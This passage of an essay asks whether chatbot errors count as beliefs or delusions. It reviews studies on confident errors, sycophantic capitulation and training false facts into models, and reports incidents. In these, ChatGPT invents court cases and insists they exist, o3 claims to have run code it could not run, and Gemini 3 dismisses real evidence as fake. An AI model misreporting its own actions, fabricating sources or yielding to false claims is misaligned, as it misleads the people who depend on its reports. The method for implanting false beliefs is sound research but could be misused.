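The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The larger Qwen model made errors on 25 per cent of the questions and the smaller one on 40 per cent, but on the first three measures a greater share of the larger model's errors were confident.

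It is hard to say how common these "delusions" are, because the shares depend so much on how confidence is measured. Mistral has the fewest when confidence is judged by repeated answers and by far the most when it is judged by what the model states. The very high figures probably reflect a habit of claiming near-certainty about everything. Suppose a model states 100 per cent confidence in nine correct answers and 50 per cent in a tenth. The average is 95 per cent, so every wrong answer for which it also states 100 per cent counts as a delusion. Nine of its ten correct answers are above the average too, so exceeding it is hardly a sign of extraordinary conviction.

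Xu and colleagues then tested whether models' confident errors persist more than their other errors. They first told the models to answer "I don't know" when they lacked the information. With the simplest version of this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B withheld 4 per cent of its confident errors on TriviaQA and 19 per cent of its other errors. With the version that produced the most refusals, it withheld 40 per cent of its confident errors and 70 per cent of the others.

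In a second test, they trained the models further on 10,000 questions, replacing wrong answers with "I don't know". When half of the training answers were "I don't know", Llama withheld 73 per cent of its confident errors and 91 per cent of its other errors. But it declined 57 per cent of all questions, although it had originally been wrong about only 29 per cent. So the training had also taught it to refuse many questions it could have answered correctly.

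Finally, they showed each model its own answer and told it to reply "I insist" only if it was sure the answer needed no improvement. The models insisted on confident errors considerably more often than on other errors.

According to one sentence, larger models' refusal rate for delusions "consistently surpasses" their rate for hallucinations, which contradicts this pattern. But the next sentence concludes that models are *less* likely to reject delusions. That conclusion fits the detailed results for the smaller models, so "surpasses" is probably a slip.

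### How much follows from the definition

We should expect most of these results from the way Xu and colleagues define delusions. They select the errors a model is most confident about, then tell it to withhold answers when it isn't confident, and it withholds these errors less often than its other errors. The "I insist" test is similar, especially if confidence is measured by asking the model whether its answer is true. We would likewise expect people who are sure of a wrong quiz answer to be less willing to leave the question blank.

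Keeling and Street doubted that existing measures of a model's confidence track anything, so it is useful to know that the measures predict what the model will do. But none of the three tests gives the model any evidence against its answer. The model is told to be cautious, retrained or asked to think again. Similarly, a patient who repeats a delusion after being told to think carefully hasn't yet been shown evidence against it.

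Xu and colleagues did supply evidence, and their result was different. They retrieved 20 relevant passages for each TriviaQA question and put them in the context before the model answered. Llama's confident errors fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent of all questions, a drop of 65 per cent, and its other errors fell by 68 per cent. Confident and other errors fell by 68 and 69 per cent respectively for Qwen2.5 7B, and by 72 and 55 per cent for Mistral. So confident errors were about as easy to prevent as other errors once the right information was available. DS, by contrast, kept his delusion even though his father repeatedly told him who he was.

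The comparison isn't exact, because the models received the passages before answering. A fairer test would have a model answer "Leeds" and defend that answer before it is shown the birth certificate.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues discarded an answer unless at least one of three other models agreed with it. This removed 65 per cent of Llama's ordinary errors but only 41 per cent of its confident ones, and it also removed some correct answers. Different models presumably share many of their confident errors because they learned them from similar text.

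Experiments with invented facts support this explanation. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities and mixed in wrong answers. As the proportion of wrong answers rose, confident errors became much more common if the wrong answers to a question were all the same. If the wrong answers varied, the model made more hesitant errors instead. Some confident errors appeared even when all the training answers were correct. For each of these, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions that shared a single answer, which the model seems to have carried over. When Xu and colleagues removed those similar questions and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of answers.

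These causes make the word "delusion" less apt. A model that learns a widespread mistake from its training text is much like a child who learns a common myth at school. Psychiatrists wouldn't call the child deluded, because the DSM excludes beliefs that are ordinary in a person's culture.

### True claims that give way

Models also abandon claims that they ought to keep. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established facts:

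- The Earth is round.
- The Moon landings happened.
- Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is true.
- 2 + 2 = 4.

Eight of the models were available in October 2025. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were successors available in February 2026. Sokol and colleagues used appeals to friendship ("trust me"), scepticism about knowledge that comes only from training data, the model's own earlier concessions, and criticism of how it was arguing, but never offered evidence about the facts themselves. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment about the fact.

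Every model could be made to give in. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns. Some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after accepting that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world with a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Several of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship. They gave in only after conceding that their confidence merely reflected their training data, and that they therefore couldn't rule out any particular claim.

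This is almost the reverse of a delusion. Flores mentions a patient who said that his own hand was his doctor's. Asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, he replied that the doctor had three arms and so must have three hands. The patient invents a bad argument to keep a false claim, whereas the model accepts a bad argument and drops a true claim. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model took the sensible course of admitting that it couldn't refute the argument while still asserting the fact. A philosophy student who can't refute Descartes's suggestion that a demon is deceiving her normally still believes that she has hands.

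We can't tell from the study how often models give in, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so even once. They say in one place that a conversation stopped when the model gave in, and in another that it continued for 20 turns regardless. The difference matters because a model that quickly returns to the truth is less worrying than one that doesn't. They also didn't test any people.

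It is also doubtful whether the models changed their minds in any sense. One prompt told the model to drop all caveats and state plainly that the fact was false. A model that complies may only be following an instruction, or playing a part as Shanahan and colleagues describe. Sokol and colleagues excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might go along with the user without saying so.

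Earlier research makes a general tendency to agree with users quite plausible. Sokol and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that assistants tend to side with the user whether or not the user is right. This tendency, called *sycophancy*, probably arises because the people who rated answers in training preferred agreement. Anthropic has since reported training Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than the models in the study, on artificial examples of users pushing back. But simply making models less likely to change their answers would not be an improvement. Sokol and colleagues also cite Wilie and colleagues, who found that even large models performed close to chance when they had to decide whether new information should change a conclusion. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

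In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores holds that anyone who believes something must be able to update that belief *rationally* in light of evidence. Giving in to flattery isn't rational updating. But a model that gives in to flattery and also uses retrieved passages well might still have this ability, with sycophancy blocking it as strange experiences do in patients with delusions. This description is reasonable for a model that usually weighs evidence well when nobody is pressing it, but too generous for one that agrees with whatever it read last.

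### Corrections that last for one conversation

Suppose a user shows the chatbot the birth certificate and it accepts that the novelist was born in Bristol. The correction is in the context but not in the weights, so the chatbot may say Leeds again to the next user. False corrections disappear in the same way. Sokol and colleagues started each run with a fresh conversation, so a model that had just agreed that the Earth was flat could firmly reject the idea at the start of the next run.

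Patients such as AR and DS also relapse. But DS remembered the correction when he rejected it, since he claimed that the impostor had come back. The chatbot in the new conversation has no record of the birth certificate, so it isn't resisting that evidence.

The chatbot is more like an amnesic patient who learns that a friend has died and forgets it by the afternoon. We would normally say that he believed it for an hour or so and then lost the belief. We can say something similar about the chatbot if we count the conversation as the believer, but the correction did not change the trained model. Some chatbots keep notes and add them to later conversations with the same user, which makes the correction last longer but still does not change the weights.

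To correct the trained model itself, developers have to change its weights. They can do this, and researchers can implant false facts in the same way. But changing the weights isn't obviously a way of giving the model evidence. When Xu and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know", they didn't give the models any reason to doubt their answers. They only adjusted the weights until the answers changed. This is more like pouring ice water into AR's ear than asking LU about her grandmother.

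Training on ordinary text is a better candidate, since the text may contain evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues would call the result a change of association rather than a response to reasons. In the experiments with invented facts, the outcome depended on how often and how consistently a wrong answer occurred. Frequency is some evidence of truth, because people tend to repeat facts more consistently than mistakes. But if a hundred web pages have copied the same error about the novelist, a single page showing her birth certificate may make almost no difference to what the model learns.

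## Whether the false claim fits with other beliefs and guides action

Someone who holds a false belief normally acts on it. If the quiz player still thinks that the novelist was born in Leeds, she will go to Leeds when she wants to see the house. Patients with delusions often don't act on them. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the term "schizophrenia", noticed this early in the twentieth century. According to *double bookkeeping and doxasticism* (2019), he wrote that patients who professed to be dogs often did not bark, and that those who claimed to be kings, emperors or popes mostly did "quite banal work".

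This is called double bookkeeping, as if the patient kept one set of books for the delusion and another for daily life. Bortolotti (2010), in *Double bookkeeping in delusions*, applies the term to speech as well as conduct, since patients may also endorse things that conflict with the delusion. The term therefore covers different kinds of mismatch. A man who says he is an emperor but never gives an order fails to act on his claim. A man who is friendly to the woman he calls an impostor acts against his claim, since he would have reason to avoid her if he believed it. The woman who told an interviewer that her husband had been cremated, and also that he was a patient in the same hospital, contradicted one statement with another.

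Other patients act on their delusions and seriously harm themselves or others. The man who shot at his second head thought it belonged to a man he suspected was his wife's lover. Noordhof mentions a mother who became convinced that her daughter was an impostor and refused to eat because she feared poison. Some Cotard patients stop eating and speaking, retain their urine and no longer react to painful stimuli. Nearly one in five people with delusions of misidentification, a group that includes the Capgras and Frégoli delusions, have behaved violently because of them. The true figure may be lower, because journals are probably more likely to publish dramatic cases.

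Less dramatic behaviour can also show that a patient has thought a delusion through. Many patients who thought that someone close to them was a double, or that a stranger was someone they knew in disguise, watched the person intently and asked about past events, which is a sensible way to deal with a suspected impostor. They did the same while recovering, presumably to check whether they had been wrong. Noordhof adds that even stating a delusion has bad consequences for the patient, which suggests real conviction.

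### Lost motivation or no belief

Bortolotti and Broome (2012), in *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions*, give an early version of Miyazono and Bortolotti's explanation that these patients believe their delusions but lack the motivation to act. Besides emotional disturbance and a loss of will, they mention surroundings that don't support a very strange belief. A patient on a psychiatric ward who believes he is an emperor has no court or army, and nobody obeys him, so he would find it hard to keep acting like an emperor even if he wanted to.

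In *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, Porcher (2018) sets out the rival explanation, preferred by Currie and other non-doxasticists, that these patients don't believe what they say. If a man never looks for his wife because he lacks motivation, he should also be slow to act on his ordinary beliefs, and should seldom phone his friends or go out. If he arranges outings, complains about the food and keeps up with his bills, lost motivation is a poor explanation. It is hard to tell which explanation fits Bleuler's emperors. They had enough motivation to do the chores they were given, but that takes less initiative than claiming a throne.

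Lost motivation also explains inaction much better than it explains action that goes against the delusion. It could stop a man from searching for his wife, but it wouldn't make him pleased to see the impostor. Noordhof's excuses explain that pleasure better, since a woman who sounds exactly like his wife might well put him at ease. Neither explanation helps with the woman who said her husband had been cremated and was also in hospital, because nothing she said required her to act.

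### What ordinary people count as believing

Philosophers usually assume that if a patient doesn't act on a delusion, this counts against his believing it in the ordinary sense of the word. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri tested this assumption in five studies, reported in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014). In the first, 121 people in the United States read about Don, who says after a car accident that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version, he goes on eating with her, going to the cinema with her and sleeping in the same bed. In the other, he refuses to do any of these things. The researchers asked some participants whether Don believes that Katherine is an impostor, and others whether he thinks so "at least on some level". Between 90 and 100 per cent said yes in every condition, and Don's behaviour made no significant difference.

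In the second study, 202 people read that Don had called Katherine an impostor either once or every day, although he went on living with her as before. Some rated whether he believes she is an impostor, and others whether he believes she is his wife. From all five studies, Rose and colleagues conclude that frequent assertion is a stronger cue to belief than even a consistent record of other behaviour. They also found that people readily attribute both contradictory beliefs to a patient.

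This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary usage leaves open whether words or conduct should take priority. Conduct still seems to matter, since people who say Don believes Katherine is his wife presumably do so partly because he lives with her. But they attribute this belief to him in addition to the one he states. The first study may make the matter look clearer than it is, because participants could only answer yes or no and couldn't say that Don half believed something.

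The studies show how people use the word "believe", and doxasticists can fairly cite that in their favour. But Porcher wants researchers to study what is going on in the patient, which the studies don't show.

These results matter for language models because users know a chatbot mainly by what it asserts. If frequent assertion is enough for most people, they will probably say that a chatbot believes the novelist was born in Leeds if it says so every time. But Rose and colleagues asked about a human patient, and some reasons for taking a patient's assertions seriously don't apply to a chatbot. Don keeps making his even though they upset his wife and may put him in hospital. A chatbot faces no such consequences, and it will usually assert the opposite if a user asks it to play someone who thinks so. We therefore have even more need of other evidence about what a model believes, such as the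 choices it makes, the code it writes or the calculations it performs.

### Whether a model's choices follow its stated beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' choices fit the probabilities they state. They used nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and blood pressure history;
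- whether a certain player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

Each case had 16 questions. Three asked how probable the answer was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. In the kidney cases, for example, one question had the model recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent. In another, missing the disease counted as nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not.

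These three questions should get the same answer. If wrongly answering no is *r* times as bad as wrongly answering yes, or a bet wins *r* points and risks one, the model should answer yes when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 9, that threshold is 10 per cent, so a model that gives the patient a 15 per cent chance of having the disease should answer yes all three times. Its expected gain on the bet is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points. If the bet won only four points, the threshold would be 20 per cent and the model should decline.

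Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, *z*, could account for all the answers. They treat *z* as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no decision they assume that

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are numbers fitted to the question. A large β means that the belief controls the decision. Suppose α is 11 and β is 5. The model will say yes 91 per cent of the time when *z* is 15 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the time when *z* is 5 per cent. If α is 1.1 and β is 0.5, the tipping point is still 10 per cent, but the model will say yes 56 per cent of the time in the first case and 41 per cent in the second. Its belief hardly matters.

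To test the idea, they estimated *z* from a model's statements about probability and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower and tended to answer equivalent questions differently. For instance, they required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. The strongest model was largely free of this inconsistency.

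One stated probability was also nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models it gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. So on questions of this kind, a capable model acts as we would expect from what it says, whereas Bleuler's patients who claimed to be emperors generally did not act like emperors.

But the questions were about uncertain matters, and the study didn't select false claims that a model defends. A patient can be consistent about train times and the weather while asserting that he is dead, and a model might likewise make sensible decisions about kidney disease and still have an isolated false claim that guides none of its actions. Each decision was also a single answer to a set question, a limitation Smolin and Wilder acknowledge.

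They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. In an essay on the subject, Wilder points out that to count as having beliefs, a system must behave in ways we can predict by treating it as a more or less rational agent, roughly as Dennett proposes. Other kinds of predictability aren't enough. The study comes close to testing this, because the same *z* has to explain a probability, a bet and a medical recommendation.

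A further experiment tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. The researchers had two models reason about a case five times, then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities within a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same reasoning than after different reasoning. A degree of belief therefore seems to belong partly to the conversation, although each model's answers still tended to agree across conversations.

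### Training a false fact into a model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to delusion. They gave models definite false beliefs, or something like them, and tested how widely the models applied them. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world where this is true, then had a language model generate 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. This method is called *synthetic document finetuning*.

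For comparison, they also tried stating the false claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions, and editing the weights associated with the fact directly. They used 24 false facts in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
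| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

To measure *generality*, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered but the question didn't mention it. They asked for code to control a smart oven, for safety rules in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Claims from the synthetic documents and claims in the instructions usually carried over to these tasks, though egregious claims carried over less well. Claims introduced by direct editing mostly didn't carry over. The verdicts leave out ambiguous responses, so they don't measure how often a claim made no visible difference.

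To measure *robustness*, the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should say what they actually believed. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The models often abandoned claims given in their instructions but mostly kept those learned from synthetic documents, and they often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world. Longer reasoning didn't help the models reject the claims much. A version of Qwen3 32B trained on the cake claim noted that 350°F was common advice and still decided on 450°F.

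These claims resemble delusions more than the confident errors in the experiments by Xu and colleagues do, since most of those errors disappeared when the models were given the right passages to read. But agreement among documents is a good reason to believe something, and the model trained on 40,000 agreeing documents is in some ways like a person raised in a town where every cookbook gives the wrong temperature.

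The egregious claims were the main failures. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it identified the law as false.

### When a probe disagrees with the output

For their third measure, internal representation, Slocum and colleagues used probes. They first trained an ordinary probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the true and false answers to questions about the implanted facts. A false claim passed if the probe labelled it true and the real fact false. Most claims from synthetic documents passed, apart from the most egregious ones, and so did most claims in the instructions.

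In a second, harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe now classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, even though training had taught the model to assert them. It missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

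Even if a probe can pick out implanted false claims, the model may not represent them as false. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probe might be detecting some quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Similarly, a brain scan that could distinguish what a man learned from tabloids from what he learned at school might pick out many of his false beliefs, but he would still believe them. The researchers tried to rule this out by also implanting true facts in the same way. Without those facts, the probe picked out some of the claims more easily, which suggests that the way a fact enters a model leaves a detectable trace.

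They also found that the probe partly relied on internal features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. Currie might welcome this, since it suggests that the model represents some implanted claims in a similar way to suppositions. This is only weak evidence, though, and the probe also relied on features that respond to how normal a text seems.

Researchers don't agree on whether models represent truth in a way that amounts to belief. Friedman and Duede review the work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a draft dated May 2026. Marks and Tegmark found that large models separate true from false statements along a clear direction in their internal activity, and that altering this activity can change how a model treats a statement. Bürger and colleagues think there are two such directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence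 is affirmative or negative. It is unclear how much models use either direction.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes alone could not settle the question. Like Herrmann and Levinstein, they worry that a probe may detect something that merely coincides with truth. A probe also can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance, because both guide reasoning. The defence lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent reasons from that claim whether or not she believes it. To find out whether she does, we have to change the situation, perhaps by offering her new evidence or seeing what she does when her own money is at stake.

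Slocum and colleagues' results support this argument. The ordinary probe labelled claims in the instructions as true, much as it did claims from synthetic documents, but only the claims from synthetic documents held up well when someone challenged them, a difference the probe did not detect. Behaviour can mislead too, since a lawyer observed only in court will seem to believe the client's case, and Friedman and Duede accept that researchers should use both probes and behavioural tests. Researchers could usefully offer Smolin and Wilder's bets to a model with an implanted fact. If it said that cakes bake best at 450°F but declined a bet on this at good odds, we would have some reason to call the claim an acceptance rather than a belief.

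### In how many settings the claim steers the model

In double bookkeeping, a patient asserts a delusion but acts in some ways as if it were false. A man who calls his wife an impostor, for example, may still sit down to supper with her, which shows that he also takes her for his wife. A model that asserts a claim while a probe labels it false closely resembles this patient only if the signal that the probe reads also affects what the model does. A signal that never influences any output is more like a trace of the model's processing than a second belief.

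The model with the inverse cube law is a better candidate. Both the false law and the correct one affect what it writes, and because training put the false law into its weights, the conflict lies within one trained model and not just between two conversations. But the pattern is almost the reverse of the usual clinical one. Bleuler's patients kept saying they were emperors but did not act like it, whereas the model used its false law in practice and rejected the law when examining it.

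Bortolotti and Broome's appeal to lost motivation also can't explain why a claim fails to guide a model's answers, because a chatbot does the task it is given. Another possible explanation is that an instruction to find errors implies that the text contains some, which might lead a model to criticise a claim it otherwise accepts. But the instruction doesn't identify the wrong sentence, so if the model picks out the false law of gravity, it has probably kept some information that counts against that law.

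By Noordhof's criterion, a belief is the state that guides action across the widest range of situations. We can use this to compare the implanted claims. The table summarises how Slocum and colleagues' models behaved.

| Setting | Claim in the instructions | Plausible claim trained in | Egregious claim trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing code | Usually followed | Usually followed | Followed less often |
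| Answering from what it "actually" believes | Often dropped | Usually kept | Kept less reliably |
| Finding errors in a text | Often rejected | Usually accepted | Often rejected |
| Debate with another model | Often dropped | Usually kept | Kept less reliably |

By this test, the plausible claims trained into the model come closest to beliefs, because they guide its behavior in nearly every setting the researchers tested. A claim in the instructions is more like a role the model plays until someone questions it. To judge the egregious claims, we would need to know whether the false law or the correct one guides the model in more settings, and a handful of tests can't establish that. The criterion also needs adjusting before it can apply to models, because Noordhof defines belief by how it combines with desire, and it is unclear whether models have desires.

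The same test would work on errors that nobody planted. Suppose a user starts a new conversation and asks the chatbot for a walking tour of places from the novelist's childhood, without mentioning Leeds. In another new conversation, she asks which city archive is likely to hold the birth record. If the chatbot names Leeds both times, the false claim guides more than the chatbot's answers to one question. If it suggests Bristol for the tour and York for the archive, its insistence on Leeds had little influence beyond the conversation where it arose.

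## Four false model statements judged by each account of delusion

The novelist from Leeds is an invented example, but chatbots have defended real errors in much the same way. Three of the four cases here are incidents from 2023 to 2026, and the fourth is a type of error that researchers have produced many times in experiments.

### Invented court decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a powerful search engine, to look for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes the prompts. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue his side, which it did without citing any cases. When he then told it to "provide case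 law" and "show me more cases", it made up cases.

One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then becomes the story of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent. Some details were real. The Supreme Court did decide *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, for example, but "Varghese" cited it with the wrong court and year.

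When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. One affidavit suggested that it was before he gave the decisions to the court, but a later one said that it was after the judge, Castel, threatened sanctions, when Schwartz already suspected that the case was fake. The timing mattered for Schwartz, whom Castel fined $5,000 jointly with a colleague and their firm, but it matters less for judging the chatbot's answer. The questions that Castel quotes only ask whether the cases are real and give no evidence that they aren't, so we don't know whether ChatGPT would have changed its answer if shown such evidence.

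Nobody traced the cause inside the model, but Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing fits well, because Schwartz kept asking for cases that probably didn't exist, and an invented case looked more like a good answer than an admission of failure would have.

### Code that o3 could not run

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported on an early version of o3, a model that OpenAI released that month. The early version could not run code in these tests, but it told users that it had, and it defended the claim when they questioned it. In one conversation it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its reply. Another user gave it some documents, which it processed in 36 seconds, but it claimed to have needed a weekend.

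OpenAI's o3 made things up more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's internal test of this tendency. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the results, which show a hallucination rate of 33 per cent for o3 and 16 per cent for o1. But o3 was also right more often, 59 per cent of the time against 47. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and added that the cause needed more research.

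This doesn't explain the claim about the laptop. o3 may have been saying what a person given the same task could truthfully have said. Programmers run code on their laptops, and a person may well need a weekend to read a pile of documents. A lie about the weekend would also have been pointless, since most users would rather have the work done in 36 seconds.

### The year that Gemini 3 rejected

The day before Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that it was 2024 and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it. When he offered proof, it dismissed genuine web pages as computer-generated. It accepted the date only after searching the web.

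Storyboard18 reports that Karpathy attributed the error to the model's initial training data ending in 2024. That can't be the whole explanation. People always use a chatbot after its training data ends, so a model's estimate of the current date should be later than anything described in that data.

Web search didn't permanently solve the problem either. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk (2026) describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. It searched and gave the right name, but its visible reasoning included the suspicion that the news reports were "alternate reality or satire". Before answering another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated but that it would treat them as "current reality" anyway. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

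*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from November 2025, describes similar reasoning. Its author had asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model decided to treat the newsletter as fiction, partly because Google's instructions gave a date it thought was in the future. It also doubted that GPT-5 existed. Users see only a summary of this reasoning, so the wording may not be the model's.

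Sometimes the false date seems to have affected the model's work. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that the model offered to add links supporting a website's claims about a war. The user accepted, but none of the links worked. The model said it had thought 2026 was in the future. This is one person's report, and the model could have made up that explanation too.

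A team at Google DeepMind investigated the cause of this confusion about dates in Gemini 3 Flash, a related model, and published preliminary results in 2026. Developers turn a model into an assistant by training it on example prompts and answers. The team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an openly available model without this problem, and trained copies of the unfinished Gemini model on different answers to them. The copy trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro was still confused about dates. The copy trained on the answers in Olmo's data was not, and answers from two other companies' models gave similar results. So most of the confusion seems to come from the example answers.

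### A wrong answer given every time

A chatbot that answers "Leeds" ten times out of ten is making the kind of confident error that Xu and colleagues studied. Models tended to persist in these errors, but giving them relevant passages prevented most of the errors. Many seem to have come from consistent repetition in the training data.

A model can also repeat a false answer that it can identify as false. Qwen3 models give false answers to questions on censored topics, but when researchers asked them to judge whether those answers were true, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Similarly, a person who always gives the official story but can tell you which parts are false doesn't believe it. A stable false answer is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it may seem.

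### The verdicts

The table applies each account to the false claim in each case. The date column has two answers where a web search changes the result.

| Verdict | Invented decisions | Code o3 "ran" | Gemini's date | Repeated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief on Bortolotti's minimal conditions | Perhaps, within one conversation | Perhaps, within one conversation | Yes | Probably |
| Belief on Noordhof's criterion | No | No | Probably without search, unclear with it | If it also guides other tasks |
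| Imagining or role play | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Acceptance | Poor fit | Possible | No, but the true date may be accepted | Only if the model can tell it is false |
| In-between | No | No | Yes, with search | If it appears only in direct answers |

The claims about the court decisions and o3's code may meet Bortolotti's conditions because her standard is modest. ChatGPT reported that *Varghese* existed, said where to find it and supplied excerpts from it. o3 offered even more in support of its claim. Bortolotti also requires some sensitivity to evidence, which is hard to assess for *Varghese* because Schwartz doesn't seem to have given ChatGPT any. She could also deny that either model endorsed its claim, since a chatbot risks nothing by making one.

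On Noordhof's criterion, a belief guides action across the widest range of situations, and there is no sign that a belief in *Varghese* guided anything outside Schwartz's conversation. Noordhof could excuse this by the lack of any occasion to act on the belief. But an excuse explains why an existing belief has no effect, and there is little reason to think that the model had any view about *Varghese* before Schwartz asked for cases. Similarly, having no laptop might excuse o3 from running the code again, but it doesn't make it more likely that o3 believed it had run the code before.

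Role play explains both cases better. Shanahan and colleagues would say that ChatGPT continued the conversation as a helpful legal researcher would, by supplying cases. o3 played the part of a person who owns a laptop and has weekends. Currie's theory is harder to apply, because o3 may have no beliefs about its own mind that could be mistaken.

The two cases differ on acceptance, which means consistently using a claim as a premise. ChatGPT didn't do this even within *Varghese*, where the plaintiff changes partway through. o3 repeated its claim under questioning and built on it, which looks more like a policy of using the claim as a premise. The purpose of such a policy is less clear, though training may have rewarded answers that seemed thoroughly checked.

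Schwitzgebel would probably not call either case in-between, because so little of the pattern is present. Someone who remembered running code could describe the output the same way twice and wouldn't need to make up a laptop.

Gemini's claim about the date meets Bortolotti's conditions much more easily. The model drew conclusions from it, such as that recent articles must be fake. It gave reasons, acted on the claim when it edited the newsletter as fiction, and changed its answer after a search. When the model had not run a search, Noordhof would probably call the claim a belief too, because the false date influenced nearly everything the model did with recent material.

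When the model has search results, its answers follow the true date, but much of its reasoning follows the false one. The answers alone can't settle whether it now believes the true date. A person who believed the false date but was playing along with a game set in an imaginary 2026 would give the same answers.

This almost reverses Frankish's suggestion that some patients accept a delusion without believing it. Gemini's reasoning reads as though it accepts the truth for the sake of the task and believes the falsehood. If the model is playing a role at all, it does so when it says that the year is 2026. Schwitzgebel would say that the model states the right year but reasons as if that year were wrong, and occasionally makes errors in its work as a result. On his account, it neither quite believes nor quite fails to believe that it is still 2024. I find this the most accurate description of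 the model with search, though it is less helpful for predicting what the model will do next.

The repeated wrong answer fairly clearly meets Bortolotti's conditions. The model asserts the claim, often defends it, and is sensitive to evidence, since it does better when given the right passages. On Noordhof's account, the verdict depends on whether the claim also guides other tasks. The plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into models did, and an error repeated consistently in the training data might well do the same. If the error appeared only when someone asked the question directly, it would be an in-between case.

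### Delusion, confabulation or an ordinary mistake

Of the four statements, Gemini's rejection of the date most resembles a delusion. It had a single theme but was elaborated, because the model inferred that the articles, GPT-5 and sometimes the whole conversation were made up. Like the patient who decided that his doctor must have three hands, the model explained away good evidence with a less plausible story. Its suspicion of Karpathy also somewhat resembles a delusion of persecution.

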